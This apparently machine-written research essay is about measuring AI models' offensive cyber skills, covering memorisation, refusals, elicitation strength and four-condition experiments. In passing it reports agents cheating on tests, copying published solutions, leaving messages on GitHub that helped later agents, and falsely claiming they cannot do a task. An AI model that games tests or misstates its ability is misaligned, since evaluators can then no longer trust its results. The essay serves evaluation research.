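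The 14 points don't measure Sol's skill either, because a model that remembers an answer might also have been able to find it in the records. Kassianik and colleagues say that the results fit memorisation but don't show how the models got the answers. Some answers may be easy to guess from the question. But if guessing explained everything, the three low-scoring models should have guessed more answers too, unless they were less willing to answer without evidence.

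There is less evidence that models have memorised the flags in hacking tests. Benkraouda and colleagues gave models only the challenge descriptions and asked for the flags. Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of the picoCTF challenges, apparently two of 27, and no model gave an exact flag for any NYU-CTF challenge.

They also renamed or reworded challenges that each model had already solved and reran them. On picoCTF, scores fell by at most 5 points. On NYU-CTF, they fell by about 8 points for Opus 4.7 and by 25 to 30 for GPT-5. These drops are weak evidence of memorisation, because agents don't reliably repeat their successes. Scores would probably fall somewhat even if the challenges were rerun unchanged, especially on NYU-CTF, where the models solve fewer challenges.

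New challenges avoid most of the problem. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in live competitions before anyone had published solutions. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, the agents scored 6.3% in these competitions and 14.4% on the reused NYU-CTF challenges. Some of that gap may arise because the live challenges were harder. Giving an agent web search on reused challenges raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the extra flags came from published solutions.

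### The price of stronger elicitation

Web search can also help a model legitimately, for example by finding a tool's manual, so a tester who removes it to prevent copied answers will miss some of the model's real ability. Other forms of elicitation, such as longer runs and fewer safeguards, involve the same trade-off because they help a model finish hard tasks but also give it more chances to find a shortcut.

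Suppose testers try three setups on the same 100 tasks (the figures are invented):

| Setup | Valid solves | Invalid solves | Flags captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on, no internet | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Filters off, no internet | 35 | 3 | 38 |
| Filters off, open internet | 42 | 14 | 56 |

Giving the model internet access adds seven valid solves and eleven invalid ones. Testers who withhold access miss the seven, while those who allow it and only count flags report 56 solves. Reading the transcripts shows that 42 are valid, but the model might have solved some of the other 14 tasks legitimately if it hadn't found a shortcut, so its ability in that setup is between 42 and 56. This range gets wider as invalid solves become more common, and refusals produce the same kind of range.

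Open internet access can also let one run influence others that testers treat as separate. In AISI's tests of July 2026, one agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, and AISI found that later agents used the accounts and files the first agent had left behind. A later run that succeeds with this help overstates what one agent can do alone.

Reviewing runs takes time. AISI says cheating slows down its evaluations and can invalidate a result, as it did for much of METR's work on Sol. Testers with only a few days before a release may have to choose between a permissive test they can't fully check and a stricter one that misses some ability.

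### Which skills are most exposed?

The evidence is much better for some of these errors than for others.

| Error | Most exposed skill | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using a different bug | Exploit development in real software | Measured in ExploitGym |
| Solving a puzzle with little of the intended skill | Reverse engineering on easy puzzles | Measured on picoCTF |
| Remembering an answer | Investigating well-known past attacks, a defensive skill | Strong signs on BOTS v1 |
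| Remembering a published exploit | Exploiting the Linux kernel | Conjecture |
| Cheating | Long network attacks and exploit development | Conjecture |

Memory could explain some of the kernel successes, because some of ExploitGym's kernel bugs come from a Google programme that publishes working exploits and detailed explanations. The judges are supposed to reject a copy of a public exploit, but they would have more trouble spotting a method that the model only partly remembered. Memory can't explain every success, because GPT-5.4 exploited a browser-engine bug that was first reported after its training data ended.

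Cheating may be most common in long network attacks and exploit development because those tasks are hard and leave a model stuck for longer. Networks also contain more systems for an agent to attack by mistake or on purpose.

Tests like CyberBinGym, which ask a model to trigger a known bug, guard better against unintended solutions, because an input that relies on some other flaw will usually affect the fixed version of the program too and score nothing. If testers compared such a score with a simple count of exploit flags, only the exploit score would include successes through the wrong bug. On ExploitGym, that would add ten percentage points to GPT-5.5's exploit score and make it appear to trail the trigger score by ten points less.

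## How can an experiment tell refusal, weak elicitation and missing ability apart?

Testers can run the same tasks on the safeguarded model and on a version that doesn't refuse, first with the usual tools and budget and then with much better tools and a larger budget. If the score rises when only the refusals are removed, refusals were lowering it. If it rises again with better tools and a larger budget, weak elicitation was lowering it too.

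Reading transcripts can't replace an experiment, because a reader can usually see that a model refused but often can't tell why it failed. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) had two AI reviewers label the same 120 transcripts of agents at work on security and coding tasks. The reviewers agreed every time on whether the model had refused, and 93% of the time on whether it had succeeded. When an agent had failed to trigger a bug or to prove that a patch worked, they agreed on the type of failure only 35% of the time.

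### Four runs of the same tasks

The design has four steps:

1. Testers choose tasks for each offensive subskill and estimate how hard each task is for a human expert.
2. They get a non-refusing version of the model, ideally a helpful-only model with the provider filters off.
3. They write down what counts as default and as strong elicitation before they start.
4. They run every task in all four combinations and count only valid solves.

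| | Default elicitation | Strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded model | A | C |
| Non-refusing version | B | D |

For each skill, the letters stand for scores out of 100. The points that the safeguarded model misses under default elicitation then split into three parts:

refusal part = B − A

elicitation part = D − B

unexplained part = 100 − D

Unlike the correction based on refusal counts, testing a non-refusing version of the model doesn't require a guess about how the original would have done on the tasks it refused. It also catches refusals that a transcript hides. To tell "cannot" from "will not", *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal if it declines without giving a reason, but not if it only claims inability. Those rules would miss a refusal if the model falsely claimed it couldn't do the task, but the non-refusing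 version would probably solve the task and show that the claim was false.

Missing ability is only one possible cause of the unexplained failures. Some tasks may be impossible, the non-refusing version of the model may still hold back, and better elicitation than anyone tried might have worked.

Strong elicitation needs a large enough budget and feedback on failed attempts. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of security tasks that agents carry out from start to finish, varied the time limit from 30 to 90 minutes and the budget from $1 to $10 per task. Larger limits brought diminishing returns. Claude Opus 4.5 did badly on small budgets because it costs more per token, but it could get the best results when the budget was large enough. Feedback on a failed attempt also helped, while a second attempt without feedback usually failed again.

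Testers who choose the conditions after seeing the results can make either part of the gap look bigger. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for rigour in these experiments so that testers don't underestimate models. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation's plan in advance and reporting the evaluation.

### An invented example

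Suppose testers run this experiment on web exploitation and binary exploitation. All the numbers are invented.

| | Safeguarded, default (A) | Non-refusing, default (B) | Non-refusing, strong (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web exploitation | 70 | 75 | 85 |
| Binary exploitation | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Gap | 50 | 25 | 25 |

For binary exploitation, the refusal part is 30 points, the elicitation part is 10 and the unexplained part is 40. For web exploitation, the same parts are 5, 10 and 15 points.

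Removing the refusals halved the gap between the two skills, to 25 points, because the safeguarded model had refused far more of the binary tasks. Better elicitation then raised both scores by 10 points and left the gap unchanged. Weak elicitation had therefore made the model look worse at both skills without adding to the gap.

### The order changes the split

The example leaves out condition C, the safeguarded model with strong elicitation. Suppose that model scores 80 on web exploitation and 22 on binary exploitation. Extra time and tools hardly help with the binary tasks, because refusals still end most of the runs.

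A tester who improved elicitation first would see the gap grow from 50 to 58 points. Removing the refusals afterwards would cut it to 25.

| Order | Gap due to refusals | Gap due to weak elicitation | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals first | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Elicitation first | 33 | −8 | 25 |
| Average of the two | 29 | −4 | 25 |

The remaining gap is the same in every row, so the order of the changes doesn't matter to a tester who cares only about that gap. The order does affect the other two columns, because some binary tasks need both the removal of refusals and better elicitation. Removing refusals alone adds 30 points and better elicitation alone adds 2, but together they add 40.

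The simplest solution is to publish all four scores for each skill, so that readers can work out either split. If there is room for only one split, removing refusals first suits a question about the model's ability. Improving elicitation first shows what a customer with the public model would gain from better tools. Averaging the two splits is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't show the eight binary points that need both changes.

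David and Gervais ran all four conditions on a small scale with Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google. They tested the official model and a derivative that an outsider had altered to refuse less, each with two scaffolds. The strict scaffold accepted only correctly formatted commands, while the forgiving one repaired common mistakes and gave the model a list of files to start from. Each condition had 50 runs on the same ten security tasks.

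| | Strict scaffold | Forgiving scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Official model | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Altered model | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

Switching models adds 10 points in the strict scaffold and 20 in the forgiving one. The official model failed all 50 strict runs because it misused its tools. The forgiving scaffold eliminated those failures, but the model then failed for other reasons.

By the definitions above, the refusal part is 10 points. But the official model didn't refuse in any of its 150 security runs, so something else about the altered model must have raised the score.

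### A software engineering control

David and Gervais could see this because they also gave both models ordinary coding tasks, such as finding a parsing error or a mistaken condition, and the altered model did far better on these too.

| Gemma 4 31B | Official model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Security tasks | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Ordinary coding, 12 tasks | 0% | 40.0% |
| Ordinary coding, 8 tasks | 0% | 37.5% |

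In the other model families, the altered Qwen2.5-Coder solved fewer security tasks than the original (2.0% versus 5.3%), and the altered Llama 3.1 solved none because it kept misusing its tools.

David and Gervais credit a gain to the removal of safety training only if four conditions hold. The less restricted model must do better on the security tasks. The original model must refuse more often or leave out more of the security work. The original's losses must come at steps that the security work requires, rather than from general trouble with planning or tools. Finally, the gain must not appear to a similar degree on ordinary coding tasks. The Gemma models did not meet the last condition.

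Parsing errors are a poor control for binary exploitation, though, because they involve none of its low-level difficulty. Debugging memory errors is a closer match. The model gets a crashing program, finds the code that wrote to the wrong part of memory, and repairs it. This requires using a debugger and tracking where data sits in memory, as writing an exploit does, but the result is a fix that any software company would want. A provider's filter might still block some of these tasks, so testers should count refusals on the control too.

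In the invented example, suppose memory debugging scores 60, 60 and 70 in the three conditions. The score doesn't change when refusals are removed, so the two versions are probably equally skilled, and the 30-point gain on binary exploitation probably came from removing refusals. If debugging had risen from 60 to 75, up to half of that gain could have come from a generally better model.

The control also helps explain the remaining 25-point gap. With strong elicitation, the model scores 85 on web exploitation, 70 on memory debugging and 60 on binary exploitation. If the three sets of tasks are equally hard for people, 15 points of the gap come from a weakness in low-level work unrelated to attacking, and the other 10 are specific to writing exploits.

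### What can spoil the comparison

A control can detect the general side effects of helpful-only training but may miss extra training that one version received in the skill being tested. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two kinds of access for security users. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained both to refuse less and to be better at tasks such as developing exploit chains. Comparing Sol with GPT-5.6-Cyber would count the extra training as part of the refusal effect, and a control such as a memory-debugging score might barely change. Comparing Sol with and without Daybreak Blue is cleaner, although the model's learned refusals remain.

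Unequal difficulty affects the remaining gap most. If the binary tasks are harder than the web tasks, a model with no particular weakness will still score lower on them. Cybench rates each task by how long the first human team took to solve it, so testers can use those times to match tasks across skills. Irregular estimates difficulty before each run of its FrontierCyber suite, then adjusts the estimate to fit how models performed. Matching tasks by the adjusted estimates would hide a lag in one skill, because testers would rate binary tasks as hard when models fail them, match them with web tasks that models also fail, and find no gap.

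Scores near the top or bottom of a test also show little. If the web exploitation score had been 97 without refusals, better elicitation could have added at most three points, and the gap would have seemed to shrink. Epoch AI found that near-saturated benchmarks similarly hid Claude Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 in exploit development. At the other end, every version of Gemma 4 scored zero on triggering bugs and verifying patches, so David and Gervais's experiment can't show whether refusals affect those skills.

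Many tests also have too few tasks for each skill. With 20 tasks per skill, the 95% interval around the final 25-point gap would extend about 27 points either way, so it would include zero. With 100 tasks per skill, the margin would be about 12 points. Cybench has only 40 tasks in total. Repeating tasks helps less than adding new ones, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. If David and Gervais's 150 security runs per model were independent, chance would produce a difference as large as theirs about once in 90,000 times. When they counted by task instead of by run, they found it would happen about once in 40 times.

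Finally, a provider can change its systems between runs, as may have happened between Kassianik and colleagues' two tests of the GPT-5.6 models. Testers can guard against this by mixing runs of the four conditions over the same few days, with the control in each, and by logging the account's verification status.

### Results before and after safeguards

Outsiders can rarely get a non-refusing version of a closed model, so they depend on what its developer publishes. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, ask companies to test a model's dangerous skills before adding safeguards, test afterwards whether it refuses, and report both results. If the details are too sensitive to publish, companies would share them with government bodies.

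One study found that companies rarely tested their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI came closest, with o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version but didn't report how often it refused, and Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Meta described some of its models as having no guardrails, but those models still refused some requests.

The researchers tested four models on dangerous chemistry to show what having both results adds. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated the models' knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice questions mild enough that the models almost never refused. They measured refusal with 39 openly dangerous requests.

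| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o and o1 knew about the same amount of chemistry, but GPT-4o answered at least three times as many dangerous requests. If the test had included only those requests, o1 would have looked much like Gemini, which knew far less. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the work, sets illustrative limits of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance, which FAR.AI says are arbitrary. By those limits, o1 is dangerous but well guarded, GPT-4o is dangerous and badly guarded, and Gemini and the fourth model aren't dangerous. With an accuracy limit of 80%, none of the four would count as dangerous.

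A chemistry question can test knowledge without asking for anything harmful, but this approach won't work for exploit development, because the proof that a model can write an exploit is a working exploit. Memory debugging is about as close as a harmless task can get, but it tests a related skill rather than exploit writing itself.

By 2026 developers had adopted part of the proposal. OpenAI (2026) says that some outside cyber tests deliberately lower its safeguards to measure underlying ability, so the results don't show how its public models behave. According to onyxdigital's blog post *It was in the system card*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports four cyber benchmarks and notes each time that the safeguards were off. Readers therefore know what those scores measure, but not how the public model would have scored. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that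 Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests once its instructions included a refusal policy, a result that measures willingness rather than skill.

Many academic papers don't report how they elicited a model's skill either. *Frontier Lag* argues that without that information, a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about one test setup.

### Which conditions have studies tested?

Most published studies cover two of the four conditions.

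| Study | Safeguarded, default (A) | Safeguarded, strong (C) | Non-refusing, default (B) | Non-refusing, strong (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym | 0% | – | 13.4% | – |
| Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol on Cybench | 9.4% | – | 87.2% | – |
| Turtayev and colleagues, GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF | 31% | 93% | – | – |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 exploiting bugs on CyberBinGym | – | – | 12% | 25% |
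| David and Gervais, Gemma 4 31B on ten security tasks | 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

In the ExploitGym, Cybench and CyberBinGym rows, "non-refusing" means only that the researchers had trusted access, so learned refusals may remain. Wijayadi and colleagues' strong condition allowed three attempts instead of one, which is a modest improvement.

Other studies made only some of the measurements needed. Campbell and colleagues counted how often safeguarded models refused defenders, but did not assess how good the answers were. Lukošiūtė and Swanda scored compliance and accuracy separately, and Jones and colleagues measured skill alongside refusals, but both studies tested only models that still had their learned refusals.

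An experiment on a model that refuses nothing needs only two conditions, because the model's safeguarded and non-refusing scores should be the same. DeepSeek V4 Flash's ten-point gain on Cybench from a larger budget is therefore a fair estimate of the part of its gap that comes from elicitation at those two budgets. But the gain is a total across all skills, so it can't show whether any one skill lagged.

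Only David and Gervais's study in the table covers all four conditions, and its control shows that the gain from switching models wasn't due to refusals. Wijayadi and colleagues come closest to comparing skills, since they measured triggering and exploiting on the same bugs. None of the five studies combines all four conditions with separate scores for each skill and a low-level programming control.
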